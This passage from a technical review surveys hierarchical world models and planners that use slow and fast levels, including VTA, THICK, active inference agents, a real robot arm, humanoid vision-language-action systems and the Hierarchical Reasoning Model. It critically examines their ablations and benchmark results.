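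On videos of balls that changed colour when they hit a wall, the model placed boundaries at the bounces and colour changes. But Kim and colleagues had to limit the number of segments and the length of each. Without these limits, the model failed to find sensible segments and behaved like an ordinary RSSM.

Learned boundaries are most useful for planning, because a model can predict the state at the next boundary without generating the frames in between. Kim and colleagues trained VTA and an RSSM on a million frames from an agent wandering through a maze, and VTA learned to treat each hallway as one segment. The agent then had to find a place in the maze, given a small picture of the area around that place. It simulated every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, compared the predicted states with the picture, and took the first action of the sequence that matched best.

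The agent could go forward, turn left or turn right. Suppose each jump covered a hallway five steps long. Five jumps would then cover 25 steps, with 243 sequences to compare. Planning those 25 steps frame by frame would mean comparing about 850 billion sequences.

With the same computational budget, VTA reached the goal much faster than the RSSM over 5,000 episodes. The two models had fitted the training videos about equally well, so the gain came from the jumps rather than a better model of the maze. The task also suited jumping, because the agent could not turn around inside a hallway and had real choices only near the intersections.

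### Predicting the next event

*Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics* (Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed limits with a penalty. Its system, THICK, adds a list of 16 numbers, called the context, to an RSSM. Training penalizes the model whenever the context changes, so the model learns to change it only when the benefit outweighs the penalty, and each change marks a boundary.

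The upper level learns to predict the situation just before the next context change, including the agent's action, the time until then and the reward collected in the meantime. In a dungeon game, it might predict that the agent will stand at a locked door and open it. The lower level then predicts how the context changes. Gumbsch and colleagues chose the moment before the change because the agent standing at a door is easier to predict than the unknown room behind it. Since several events could come next, the upper level also learns a few categories of outcome, such as picking up an object or crossing the water.

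In four dungeon tasks, Gumbsch and colleagues picked out moments that mattered for success, such as picking up a key, and found that the context changed within one step of these moments 89–97% of the time.

THICK uses its upper level for planning in two ways. One builds on Dreamer, an agent that learns from imagined sequences of 15 steps. If the reward comes much later than that, its value spreads back to earlier states only slowly. THICK therefore mixes in an estimate of what will follow the next event, with a weight of 10%. This agent matched or beat Dreamer in all the dungeon tasks. Its advantage tended to grow as the corridor between a key and its door got longer, until neither agent found the reward.

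The other use builds on PlaNet, an agent that plans by trying out random action sequences in its model. With THICK, the upper level searches for a promising sequence of events and makes the first event a subgoal, and the lower level searches for actions that lead to it. On a simulated robot arm, this planning method made no difference when the task was short and every bit of progress earned a reward. It helped when rewards were rare and on longer tasks, such as opening a door or picking up a ball.

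Gumbsch and colleagues report that model size did not strongly affect performance in these tasks, so the gains probably do not come from extra parameters. However, the comparison with Dreamer does not isolate the effect of the upper level, because THICK also has a context that serves as a long-lasting memory.

### Fixed clocks or learned boundaries

The available comparison between fixed clocks and learned boundaries is not fair, because VTA had only a quarter of the clockwork model's parameters. In the tests by Saxena and colleagues, VTA had the worst mean rank, but it was second best at predicting the sequence of rooms and at remembering the digits at the end of the 1,000 frames. Restarting its lower level at each boundary also caused sudden jumps in the video, and in one case a walking person vanished. This restarting is specific to VTA, and a model can learn boundaries without it.

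Even when a model learns its boundaries, someone still has to choose a speed by hand. Kim and colleagues set limits on the segments, and Gumbsch and colleagues set the penalty for a change, which they recommend tuning for each new task. Fountas and Zakharov favour Variational Predictive Routing, a method that they developed with Qinghai Guo. At every level, it compares the assumption that nothing has changed with the assumption that the change the model predicted has happened. A level updates if the second assumption fits the new frame better, or if the first fits so badly that the mismatch exceeds a threshold. A level can update only when all the levels below it do. This method needs no trained boundary detector, but someone still has to set the threshold. The same group's *Long-horizon video prediction using a dynamic latent hierarchy* (2022) describes a model that also lets a state change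 only when the features it represents have changed.

For prediction alone, updating the upper levels at fixed intervals seems good enough when the slow causes are things that stay the same, such as textures and digits. Updating at event boundaries has a clearer advantage in planning, because a subgoal such as an open door is a more useful target than whatever the scene looks like 36 frames later. It should also cope better with videos that run faster than those in training, since updates would come sooner, whereas with fixed intervals each state would have to cover more events. A direct test would compare the same network with updates at events and with updates at regular intervals of the same average length. Higher areas of the cortex could also update in either way, since the evidence that they do so at event boundaries is inconclusive.

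### World models in 2026

Recent world models mostly plan with predicted features instead of generating video. When a model plans far ahead one step at a time, prediction errors accumulate and the number of possible action sequences grows rapidly (*H-JEPA*, 2026).

Solving the first problem may not require slow levels. *Fast LeWorldModel* (2026) describes a model that predicts a future state from the present state and the planned actions up to that point, without predicting the states in between. This slowed the growth of errors and improved planning on four tasks. But the planner still had to search through long sequences of individual actions, so the paper proposes hierarchical planning.

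H-JEPA keeps slow levels, with its higher levels predicting over long strides and its lower levels over short ones. The paper cites the gradient of intrinsic timescales in the cortex as a precedent. When some features of the data changed faster than others, the higher levels discarded the fast details they could not predict over their strides and kept the slow ones. The slow top level in the network of Brucklacher and colleagues has a similar explanation. H-JEPA predicts learned features instead of pixels, so it is a generative model in a looser sense than the clockwork model.

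Hierarchical planning with H-JEPA outperformed single-level planning and used a fraction of the computation. The paper attributes the advantage to the upper level's ability to judge progress at the same level of abstraction as the goal and to split a long task into easier parts. Only the second ability clearly depends on working over longer stretches of time. The comparison was not between networks of equal size that differ only in speed, so the single-speed control of 2021 is more informative about the effect of speed.

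*Drive-HWM* (2026) describes a driving system with a slow model and a fast model. The slow model runs on a fixed schedule, once every N steps, and predicts how the scene will move. The fast model runs at every step and chooses an action from the latest camera images and the part of the slow prediction that applies to that moment. As in the capture-the-flag agent, the slow network guides the fast one between the slow network's updates.

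*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) instead uses one model for both single steps and whole subgoals. Training limits how far a single step can move the hidden state and requires each subgoal to move it by at least a learned distance. The planner can then predict the outcome of a subgoal with one evaluation of the model, however many steps the subgoal takes. The model represents timescale as distance between hidden states, so it doesn't need a separate level that updates slowly.

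Adding slow levels does not fix one weakness of long-range planning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) points out that a planner searches for its model's mistakes, because a plan that exploits a mistake can look better than any plan that would work. If an upper level wrongly predicts an easy route to a distant subgoal, it will therefore tend to choose that route, and the lower level will be given a target it can't reach.

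## Agents that plan in nested discrete steps

A subgoal helps a planner only if the level below can turn it into a sequence of small steps. Many active inference models do this with discrete states. At each step the world is in one of a limited number of states, and tables give the probabilities of the next state and of what the agent will observe. In *Deep temporal models and active inference*, Friston, Rosch and colleagues (2017) stacked such tables into levels and used them to simulate a person reading.

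### How one slow state sets up a fast sequence

The slow level of the simulated bird influenced the fast level at every moment. In a discrete hierarchy, the higher state sets only how a short lower-level sequence starts, and the lower level then runs through it by its own rules. In later versions, the higher state also selects the lower level's path, which is the rule for getting from one state to the next. *Supervised structure learning* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2023) likens a state to a particle's position and a path to its momentum.

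For one value of the higher state z, the model is

p(y, x, u | z) = p(x₁ | z) · p(u | z) · ∏ₜ p(xₜ₊₁ | xₜ, u) · ∏ₜ p(yₜ | xₜ)

where x is the lower state, u is its path and y is the observation. When the lower sequence ends, z moves to its next value and the lower level starts again. The 2017 paper compares this to a clock, in which the second hand completes a circle for every tick of the minute hand. The higher level is slow by construction, without a large time constant or a penalty for changing. It can also set what the lower level prefers to observe, as in the equations of *Simulating lesion-dependent functional recovery mechanisms*.

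The simulated reader must decide whether a four-word sentence is happy or sad. Each word is a square with four quadrants, some of which contain a picture of a bird, a cat or seeds. A bird next to a cat means "flee", a bird next to seeds means "feed", and a bird diagonally opposite seeds means "wait". The higher level represents the sentence (one of six) and the reader's place in it. The lower level represents the current word and the quadrant the reader is looking at.

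In the trial Friston and colleagues describe, the reader looked at only one or two quadrants of each word. It found a cat in the first word and immediately inferred "flee", so it was sure there was a bird in a quadrant it had never looked at. In the second word it found two empty quadrants, diagonally opposite each other. This left no room for a bird next to a cat, which ruled out "flee". The six sentences allowed only "flee" or "wait" in that position, so the word was "wait". The reader then classified the sentence correctly.

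The lower level stopped looking once its uncertainty about the word fell below a threshold, so the number of fast steps per slow step varied. In this respect the reader is more like the video models that update at event boundaries than those that update on a fixed schedule.

### Choosing where to look next

Variational free energy scores beliefs about observations that have already arrived. To choose between plans, an agent needs a score for observations it does not yet have, and active inference uses expected free energy. For a plan u it is

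G(u) = −⟨D[q(x | y, u) ‖ q(x | u)]⟩ − ⟨ln p(y | c)⟩

where the angle brackets average over the observations that the plan is likely to bring. The left term measures how far those observations would move the agent's beliefs, so it rewards plans that bring information. The right term rewards plans whose observations match the agent's preferences c. The agent expresses its preferences as probabilities, as if it expected to get what it wants. The probability of choosing a plan is then proportional to exp(−G).

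The reader's one strong preference is to avoid being wrong, which it treats as exp(4), or about 54, times less likely than being right or undecided. Suppose it is evenly split between happy and sad, and one more look would settle the question. The look would provide ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of information, so G = −0.69. Declaring "happy" would provide the same information, because the reader is told whether it was right, but the even chance of being wrong adds an expected penalty of half of 4, so G = −0.69 + 2 = 1.31. The reader is therefore exp(2), or about seven, times as likely to look as to guess. Once it is 98% sure, the expected penalty for declaring falls to 0.08, and another look can provide very little information.

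The reader has preferences only at the higher level, so its eye movements within a word serve only to reduce uncertainty. A reward-maximising agent can also learn to look before it guesses, but it has to learn the value of looking from later rewards.

### The arithmetic of nested plans

Scoring every possible long plan by expected free energy would take a great deal of computation, and nesting reduces it. Suppose an agent has three levels and plans four steps ahead at each. A middle-level step covers four bottom-level steps, and a top-level step covers four middle-level steps, so the top-level plan reaches 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 bottom-level steps ahead. With five options at every step, a flat planner would have to score all 5⁶⁴ sequences of 64 steps, or about 5 × 10⁴⁴.

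The nested planner compares 5⁴ = 625 sequences at the top level and passes the first step of the best one to the middle level as its goal. The middle and bottom levels each compare 625 sequences of their own, so the agent compares 1,875 sequences before it first moves. Over all 64 steps it makes one top-level plan, four middle-level plans and 16 bottom-level plans, for a total of 13,125 sequences.

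Nested planning works only if each level can find the best way to do its part without knowing how the later parts will go. Suppose the agent has to cross a building, and the top level plans which rooms to go through. If all routes through a room are about equally good, nesting loses almost nothing. But if the key to the last door is in the first room, the agent will walk past it unless "fetch the key" is among the top level's five options. The nested planner never considers most of the 5⁶⁴ sequences, so its options limit how good its plan can be.

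### Building the levels from pixels

The reader's levels, states and probabilities were all written by hand. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston, Heins and colleagues (2024) describe a procedure that builds most of a hierarchy from data. They call the result a renormalising generative model, after a physics technique for describing a system at increasingly coarse scales.

The procedure divides images into small blocks and gives each distinct pattern in a block its own state. In an example from *Renormalising Generative Models for Active Inference* (Zaghw, Pashea and colleagues, 2026), a block of two on-off pixels shows (0,0), (0,1), (0,1) and (1,1) in turn, so its states are 1, 2, 2 and 3. The procedure records which states follow which, cuts the sequence into pairs of steps, and describes each pair by its starting state and path. These descriptions become the data for the next level, which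 groups neighbouring blocks and repeats the process. Each level therefore changes half as often as the one below.

Unlike the capture-the-flag agent, these models generate images. After learning from a film of a dove flapping its wings, a model given only a quarter of the picture filled in the rest by the sixth frame.

Friston and colleagues also used the procedure to play simplified versions of the video games Pong and Breakout. For Pong, they generated 21,280 frames in which the paddle moved at random, and kept 1,024 frames from stretches that ran from one hit to the next without a miss. Building the model took about 18 seconds on a personal computer. Its top level had 233 events, each covering four frames, and each event could lead to at most three others.

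To plan, the agent works backwards from the events that contain a hit, marks every event that can still lead to one, and avoids the rest. The top level predicts the next event on a route to a hit, the lower levels turn it into predicted images, and the agent moves the paddle to match them. It did not miss the ball in 512 frames of play, although its movements sometimes differed at random from the predicted ones. In Breakout, after training on 2,048 frames, it missed occasionally and then had to wait for a situation it recognised.

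Much of the agent's skill in Pong comes from how the training data was selected. A model that has seen only successful play can predict only successful play, and the agent acts to make its predictions come true. The training set contained 1,024 frames, but the method had to search 21,280 frames to find them, and the larger number is a fairer measure of how efficiently it learns. Random play also has to succeed often enough to provide examples, which it would not do in a game that needs fifty correct moves before the first reward. Friston and colleagues call such models "necessarily brittle" because they cannot respond to events they have not met before.

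### A humanoid robot that moves boxes

In the humanoid robot of Yuan, Sajid and colleagues (2023), in *Hierarchical generative modelling for autonomous robots*, the designers set the levels and their speeds. In simulation, the robot picked up a box, carried it to another table, opened a door by pressing a button and walked through. It has three levels:

- A planner chooses target positions for the pelvis and hands every two seconds.
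- A middle level turns these targets into joint positions 25 times a second, while keeping the robot balanced.
- A joint controller adjusts the motors 500 times a second.

One decision by the planner therefore stays in force for 50 updates of the middle level and 1,000 of the joints.

Yuan and colleagues trained the planner with Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action. They mention expected free energy only as a possible future replacement. They also trained the leg movements with rewards, which were based partly on resemblance to recordings of human walking, and used conventional engineering for the arms and joints. They call the generative model "implicit" because the software does not update beliefs or pass messages between levels as active inference describes. The planner also received the relative positions of the box and the table directly, so it did not have to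 infer them from images.

The robot still completed the task with a five-kilogram box in its way, after a push, on a five-degree slope, on slippery glass and after losing its right foot, none of which had occurred in training. It also stayed upright when the planner sent random commands. This is good evidence that the lower levels can cope by themselves. But Yuan and colleagues compared the robot only with itself under different conditions, not with a single-level controller or one whose levels ran at similar speeds, so the tests do not show how much the slow planner contributed.

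### A maze with a rule to remember

*Bridging Cognitive Maps* (Van de Maele, Dhoedt and colleagues, 2024) models two brain regions, the hippocampus and the medial prefrontal cortex. The task comes from experiments in which rodents find food in a three-corridor maze only if they visit the corridors in the right order, such as left, centre, right, centre. Returning to the centre is easy, but leaving it is harder because the animal has to remember which side it came from.

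The model's lower level, which represents the hippocampus, has a map of positions in the maze and chooses single steps and turns. Its upper level, which represents the prefrontal cortex, has a map of the stages of the task and chooses the next corridor. The upper level updates only when the lower level signals that the agent has reached the end of a corridor.

Van de Maele and colleagues used the same learning method for both maps, one that allows several hidden states to share an observation and separates them by what comes before and after. The upper map therefore learned two states for the centre corridor, one for arriving from the left and one for arriving from the right. The model chose almost perfectly when returning to the centre and correctly more than 80% of the time when leaving it, much better than an agent that chose corridors at random.

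They then stopped the upper level from carrying its beliefs forward from one stage to the next. The model still returned to the centre correctly, but its choices on leaving were no better than chance. Experimenters had found the same pattern in rodents after disrupting bursts of hippocampal activity at the decision point.

The match was looser when the model had learned three rules and had to work out which one applied. Experimenters had disrupted the prefrontal cortex of rodents just after such bursts and classified the animals' behaviour:

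| Behaviour | Disrupted rodents | Disrupted model |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the current rule | 35% | 17% |
| Followed a different rule | 20% | 14% |
| Went back and forth between two corridors | 15% | 38% |
| Went round all the corridors in turn | 10% | 17% |

The model produced every type of behaviour seen in the animals, but it went back and forth far more often than they did. Van de Maele and colleagues report that the proportion of each behaviour depends on a setting that controls how closely the model follows its best plan.

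Another experiment removed the information-seeking part of expected free energy. In the ordinary maze, preferring reward was enough. When the model's position was made harder to infer, the full version did significantly better because it could plan to visit places that would reveal where it was.

### Do these models match the cortex?

In the 2017 paper, Friston and colleagues assigned each quantity in the reader's calculations to a type of cell. The deep and superficial cells that send connections to other areas encode estimates of hidden states, inhibitory cells within an area encode prediction errors, and loops through the basal ganglia evaluate plans. They call the assignment speculative and admit to "some poetic license".

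In the reader model, superficial cells send estimates up the hierarchy and errors stay within the area, whereas in Friston and Kiebel's scheme the superficial cells send errors up. The superficial cells that project upwards respond weakly to surprise, which is less of a problem for the reader model than for standard predictive coding. But if the theory can fit the same wiring with either errors or estimates going up, the wiring is weak evidence for or against the theory.

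The simulated reader also reproduced two known brain responses. Unexpected lettering produced a small, early difference in the simulated signal, and an unlikely sentence produced a later and longer one. These resemble the early and late responses in the tone experiments of Wacongne and colleagues. However, Friston and colleagues set out to reproduce these responses, and judged the similarity by the shape of the curves. They also made the upper level wait for the lower one to finish, partly because this simplified the computation. The upper level's long-lasting activity, which they liken to recordings from the prefrontal cortex, follows from that choice.

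Yuan and colleagues liken their joint controller to the spinal cord and brainstem, their middle level to the cerebellum and their planner to the cortex, so their comparison doesn't cover fast and slow levels within the cortex. *Inferential planning in the frontal cortex* uses a hierarchical active inference model to simulate neural activity in the frontal lobe. The maze model comes closest to a test, because it predicts something nobody has yet observed, that an animal should keep returning to the same corridor if all signals from its hippocampus to its prefrontal cortex are blocked.

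### Small tasks and missing comparisons

The models differ in how much their designers fixed in advance:

| Model | Set by hand | Learned | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated reader | Everything | Nothing | The same reader with other expectations |
| Pong player | Block size, two steps per higher step, choice of successful frames | States, transitions, number of events | Nothing |
| Box-moving robot | Three levels and their speeds, arm and joint control | Planner, leg movements | The same robot under disturbance |
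| Maze model | Two levels and what each observes | Both maps, before the test | A random agent and damaged versions of itself |

None of these comparisons shows that slow and fast levels beat a good alternative. In *From pixels to planning*, Friston and colleagues do not benchmark their models because, they say, active inference aims to maximise model evidence. That is a reason to report model evidence as well as benchmark scores, but anyone deciding whether to build such an agent still needs the scores. Van de Maele and colleagues acknowledge that a single map covering both space and task could in principle solve their maze. They argue that two maps are easier to update, since a new rule requires relearning only the upper one. That seems plausible, but they did not measure how much learning it saves.

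*Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) provides one of the missing comparisons. Its agent learns how often it can expect to visit each place when starting from every other place, and uses this to plan over regions as well as single positions. It needed only three large steps to reach a goal that takes many small ones. It did much better than Q-learning, which in turn beat a flat active inference agent. This supports planning in large steps, as the hallway jumps of Kim and colleagues did, but the comparison involves a small navigation task and rather weak baselines.

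Zaghw and colleagues rewrote the renormalising models in Python and reproduced three of the original demonstrations, including a Pong-like game and a drone that looks around a three-dimensional scene. They found that the original software does not implement the published equations exactly. For example, the equations revise beliefs about a moment using both earlier and later states, whereas the software predicts forwards and then corrects with the current observation. Their proposed next steps include comparing the models with task-specific baselines.

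The same software would allow a direct test of the design claim, because the number of lower steps in each higher step is a setting. Setting it to one at every level would remove the difference in speed but keep the depth of the hierarchy and the grouping of pixels. If the Pong player then needed more frames to learn, or lost track of the ball more often, the slow levels would explain part of its original performance.

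## A robot arm that plans with slow states

In *Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference*, Fujii and Murata (2025) combined parts of several earlier designs in a planner for a real robot arm. The planner has slow and fast leaky units, like the network that controlled Yamashita and Tani's humanoid. It chooses between behaviours by expected free energy, the active inference score that favours plans for reaching a goal and for gaining information. One of its networks predicts a distant state in a single jump, much like the upper level in the system of Gumbsch and colleagues.

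The arm has five joints and a gripper. A camera faces it across a table that holds a dish, a pan, a pot, a lid for the pot, and a red ball, a blue ball or both. When the lid is on, the camera can't show whether the pot contains a ball. An experimenter taught the arm eight behaviours, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan, by steering a second arm whose movements it copied. Each recording contained two behaviours in a row and lasted 100 steps at five steps per second, so each behaviour took about 50 steps, or ten seconds.

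### Slow and fast states

The fast state depends on the slow state, its own previous value and the last joint command, and the model generates the camera image from both states. The time constants are 32 steps (6.4 seconds) for the slow state and 4 steps (0.8 seconds) for the fast one. With no input, a slow unit would keep about a fifth of its activity over the 50 steps of a behaviour, and a fast unit less than a millionth.

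Images and joint commands reach the slow state only through the fast state, as in the 2008 humanoid. Each level minimises its own free energy, and the slow level treats the fast state as its observation. The slow level therefore learns to predict the fast state, and it uses the latest value of that state to compute a posterior. Unlike in predictive coding, trained networks compute the posteriors directly, and no prediction errors pass between the levels.

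The model is also trained to predict the camera image from the slow state alone, by filling in a likely fast state. The planner relies on this because it predicts only future slow states, then must compare the result with a picture of the goal.

Fujii and Murata expected the slow state to record the progress of the task, such as where the balls and the lid are, and the fast state to record passing details. Their experiments do not examine the two states directly, so it is unclear whether each state records what they expected.

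### Sixty-four abstract actions and one jump

A plan for the arm is a sequence of 50 joint positions, and infinitely many such sequences are possible. Fujii and Murata therefore trained a network to compress each sequence into a short list of numbers and then rebuild the sequence from it. Before rebuilding, the network approximates the list as the sum of two learned codes. It finds the nearest of eight codes to the list, subtracts it, and finds the nearest of another eight codes to the remainder. For example, if the list were the single number 7.3, the first code might be 7 and the second 0.25, which add up to 7.25. Every sequence thus becomes one of 8 × 8 = 64 sums, called abstract actions.

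Another network takes the current state and an abstract action and predicts the slow state 50 steps later. To train it, Fujii and Murata turned each of the 64 abstract actions back into joint positions, ran the world model forward 50 steps without images, and used the final slow state as the target.

To choose a behaviour, the planner predicts 64 future slow states, generates an image from each and scores it as

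G = γ · ⟨(y − y*)²⟩ − I

where y is the predicted image, y* is a picture of the goal, I is the information that y would bring about the fast state, and γ sets the weight of the goal. The arm then carries out the 50 joint movements of the abstract action with the lowest G.

Evaluating all 64 abstract actions took 2.37 milliseconds, compared with 71.8 milliseconds when the model worked through each sequence step by step. The difference hardly matters for this task, because a step lasts 200 milliseconds and the arm makes one choice per behaviour. It would matter more for longer plans, since two abstract actions in a row give 4,096 combinations. Fujii and Murata leave such plans to future work, so the arm has so far planned only one abstract action at a time.

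### Results on the real arm

They tested the arm in 140 trials with balls and 24 with the lid, and counted a trial as a success if the object reached its goal within 50 steps. They compared the full system with two reduced versions and with a diffusion policy, a network that learns from demonstrations to turn random noise into a sequence of movements:

| System | Red ball | Blue ball | Opening the lid | Closing the lid | All trials |
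|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 61.4% | 74.3% | 75.0% | 100.0% | 70.7% |
| No hierarchy | 41.4% | 51.4% | 75.0% | 58.3% | 51.2% |
| No jump network | 40.0% | 21.4% | 83.3% | 66.7% | 37.2% |
| Diffusion policy | 18.6% | 25.7% | 25.0% | 50.0% | 24.4% |

The total for the system without a hierarchy doesn't match the rest of its row. If the trials were split evenly between the two colours and between opening and closing, the percentages correspond to 29, 36, 9 and 7 successes, which add up to 81 out of 164, or 49.4%. The same split reproduces the other three totals exactly. With either total, the gap of about 20 points is too large to be chance variation between trials, although Fujii and Murata do not report how much the results vary when the networks are retrained.

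The gap can't be attributed to the difference in speed, because the experiment also changed the number of levels and the type of unit. The reduced version has one level instead of two and uses gated recurrent units, which are similar to LSTM units. These units make the comparison more demanding than Yamashita and Tani's in one respect, because the reduced network could learn to remember for a long time and still did worse. Testing the same two-level network with τ = 4 at both levels would have isolated the effect of speed.

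It is more puzzling that the success rate fell by about half without the jump network. This version scored the same 64 abstract actions, but with the step-by-step calculation that the jump network had learned to imitate. Fujii and Murata say the drop suggests that abstracting actions was critical. However, this version kept the abstract actions and lacked only the jump network, so the result is about how the system predicts. One possible explanation is that the step-by-step calculation draws random samples along the way, and the jump network averages out their noise because it learned from many such runs.

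Most failures of the full system came from wrong predictions. Sometimes the gripper closed without catching the ball, and the arm still made the motion of placing it at the goal. In another case, given a scene with only a blue ball, the model predicted red balls on both the dish and the pan. The abstract action used here moves a ball from the pot to the pan, and experimenters had never demonstrated it with an empty pot. These failures fit the warning in *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* that a planner's search leads it to its model's errors.

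Fujii and Murata also compared the full system with the diffusion policy on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which an arm operates objects on a desk. The totals were close, at 37.5% and 34.8%, but the systems succeeded at different tasks:

| Task | Full system | Diffusion policy |
|---|---|---|
| Moving a slider | 43.8% | 1.6% |
| Opening or closing a drawer | 93.8% | 68.3% |
| Switching a light bulb on or off | 0.0% | 52.6% |
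| Switching an LED on or off | 11.8% | 16.7% |

The score compares whole images, so a small light may change too few pixels to affect it much, whereas moving a drawer changes many. Fujii and Murata did not investigate the cause or run the reduced versions on this benchmark.

### Opening the lid to look inside

To test whether the arm would act just to find something out, Fujii and Murata put the blue ball in the pan and closed the lid, so that a red ball might or might not be in the pot. They then scored two abstract actions, moving the blue ball to the dish, which was the goal, and opening the lid:

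| Weight of the goal (γ) | G for moving the ball | G for opening the lid | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 | Move the ball |
| 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 | Open the lid |

Solving for each term from the two rows gives a squared difference from the goal image of about 421 for moving the ball and 1,450 for opening the lid, and expected information of about 4.7 and 6.3 nats, respectively. The choice would therefore switch at a γ of about 0.0015. The weight has to be this small because the image difference is summed over thousands of pixels, while the random part of the fast state has eight variables with eight values each and can carry at most 16.6 nats.

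The information term also seems to measure more than what the robot could learn about the pot. Learning whether there is a red ball inside, a yes-or-no question, gives at most 0.69 nats. Yet opening the lid scored 1.5 nats more than moving the ball, which itself scored 4.7 nats although it reveals nothing about the pot. Much of the term must therefore come from the model's uncertainty about other things, such as details of the image.

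The arm opened the lid because Fujii and Murata had made γ a million times smaller. The simulated reader of Friston and colleagues, by contrast, switched from looking to answering without any change in its preferences. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that the arm's switch to exploring depends on their tuning γ by hand, and that they did not test whether exploring helps the arm complete a task. A natural test would be to ask the arm for the red ball when the ball might be under the lid.

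### Humanoids with a slow model and a fast controller

Robot companies have also adopted slow and fast levels, but for a different reason. Their upper level is a vision-language model, a large network trained on images and text, much of it from the internet. It can connect an instruction such as "pick up the toy car" with what the camera shows, but its size makes it slow to run. *OpenHelix* (2025), a survey of these robots, gives the example of RT-2, whose 55-billion-parameter version ran one to three times per second, while small controllers ran about 50 times per second.

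Figure's *Helix* (February 2025) describes a humanoid robot with a slow part and a fast part. The slow part, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, runs 7 to 9 times per second and reduces the scene and the instruction to a single list of numbers. The fast part, a controller with 80 million parameters, uses the latest version of that list and fresh camera images to update the upper body's movements 200 times per second. Figure trained both parts together to reproduce the movements of human operators, so the slow part learns whatever helps the fast part act. The training doesn't require it to predict what the robot will see or what the fast part's state will be.

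NVIDIA's *GR00T N1* (2025) has a similar division, with a vision-language model that runs 10 times per second and a controller that produces 120 actions per second. The controller generates actions in batches of 16, so each batch covers about 133 milliseconds. The training error again concerns only actions. To use videos without recorded actions, NVIDIA trained a separate network to rebuild a later frame from an earlier one, but this network only labels the videos.

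Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* (2026) adds a third level. A network with 10 million parameters adjusts the whole body 1,000 times per second to keep it balanced, following targets that the middle level sets 200 times per second. Figure does not give a rate for the vision-language model on top. The robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher without help, completing 61 actions in four minutes. This is impressive evidence that the whole system works, but it does not show how much the separate speeds contributed.

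Both companies call the slow part "System 2" and the fast part "System 1", terms from a psychological theory about two ways of reaching a decision, deliberate thinking and automatic reaction. The 2008 proposal is instead about slow causes that govern fast ones.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled Asynchronous System for Humanoids (DASH)*, did run a comparison with a single speed. Their system, from XPENG Robotics, uses an existing vision-language model without any further training. The four systems compare as follows:

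| System | Slow part | Fast part | What training makes the slow part predict | Single-speed comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | 7–9 hertz | 200 hertz | Actions, through the fast part | None reported |
| GR00T N1 | 10 hertz | 120 hertz | Actions, through the fast part | Baselines are other policies |
| Helix 02 | Not given | 200 hertz, and 1,000 for balance | Not given | None reported |
| DASH | 53–193 milliseconds per run | 20 hertz | Nothing new | Yes |

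The slow parts of these robots also lag behind the present, whereas the planner in Fujii and Murata's arm uses slow states to look ten seconds ahead. A vision-language model that takes 193 milliseconds to run produces a description that is already 193 milliseconds old, and if the model runs without pause, that description is nearly 0.4 seconds old by the time the next one replaces it. Figure therefore trained the fast controller to make up for this delay, using slow inputs that lagged behind the fast ones by the expected amount.

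### What two speeds add in these robots

In the single-speed version that Wang and colleagues tested, the robot waited for both parts to finish before it received new actions. It received them 9.7 times per second with the smallest vision-language model (0.8 billion parameters) and 4.1 times per second with the largest (8 billion). The two-speed version received them 20 times per second with every model size. This single-speed version lacks a fast level, whereas the earlier ablations by Yamashita and Tani and others tested what a robot or a model loses without a slow one.

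They tested four sizes of model on 50 tasks in a simulator that kept the world moving while the robot computed. Averaged over the four sizes, the single-speed version succeeded in 64.3% of episodes. Running the two parts at separate speeds, with no other change, gave 63.1%. Success rose to 67.5% only after training with slow inputs of random age, from fresh to the oldest the robot would encounter. Each average covers about 1,000 episodes, so even the 3-point advantage over the single-speed version could be due to chance.

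In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues tested whether the fast part needs its own image network, which processes the current camera picture at every update. Without this network, the fast part sees the world only through the slow part, and success with the 4-billion-parameter model fell from 69.5% to 55.0%. Retraining the large model instead brought success back only to 62.6%.

On a real humanoid with dexterous hands, the two-speed version succeeded in 23 of 24 attempts to pick up and place objects, compared with 16 of 24 for the single-speed version. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to the different methods the two versions used for blending overlapping batches of actions. The single-speed version's method assumed a fixed delay, which made the hand jerk whenever the real delay varied. The objects in these tasks stayed still, and the researchers expect a constant 20 updates per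 second to matter more when objects move.

Some research systems have slow parts that do predict the future. In *LaST0* (2026), the slow part updates once every 2, 4 or 8 steps, much like a level of the clockwork video model, and passes on a compressed prediction of how the scene will change. *Leap-VLA* (2026) points out that the link between the slow and fast parts can itself be a bottleneck, because in many robots the slow part sends the fast part only a sentence or a fixed list of numbers.

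The clearest case is *ZimaBlue* (Joy Future Academy, 2026). Its slow part has 5 billion parameters and learns to predict the next frames of video. A fast part with 500 million parameters uses the slow part's internal activity and the latest camera image to update its actions 30 times per second. On tasks absent from its training data, the robot succeeded 36.1% of the time after training on its own recordings and 46.1% after the slow part had also trained on data from other robots. Adding 60,000 hours of video, most of it without recorded actions, raised success to 66.9%, and 120,000 hours raised it to 77.8%. The slow part's architecture and speed did not change, so these gains came from what it had learned to predict.

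## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its ablations

*Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a puzzle-solving network with a slow level and a fast one, and cites the gradient of intrinsic timescales in the cortex as part of its inspiration. Unlike a song, a film or an arm movement, a Sudoku puzzle stays the same while someone solves it, so "slow" here refers to steps of computation, as it does in Dang and Rawlinson's maze agent, which adapted this design. The network has only 27 million parameters but beat much larger language models on a well-known test of abstract reasoning. Other researchers soon ran ablations to find out why.

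### Fast steps under a fixed slow state

The network has two modules of equal size. Each is a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, in which every part of the input (here, every cell of the puzzle) can draw on every other part. Let y be the puzzle, x the state of the fast module and z the state of the slow one. At step i,

xᵢ = f(xᵢ₋₁, zᵢ₋₁, y)

zᵢ = g(zᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) if i is a multiple of T, and zᵢ = zᵢ₋₁ otherwise

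The fast module runs for T steps while the slow state stays fixed, then the slow module updates once, using the fast module's latest state. After N of these cycles, an output layer produces the answer from the slow state. In the usual configuration T and N are both 2, so the slow module runs half as often as the fast one. Yamashita and Tani's humanoid robot network had learned poorly at that ratio.

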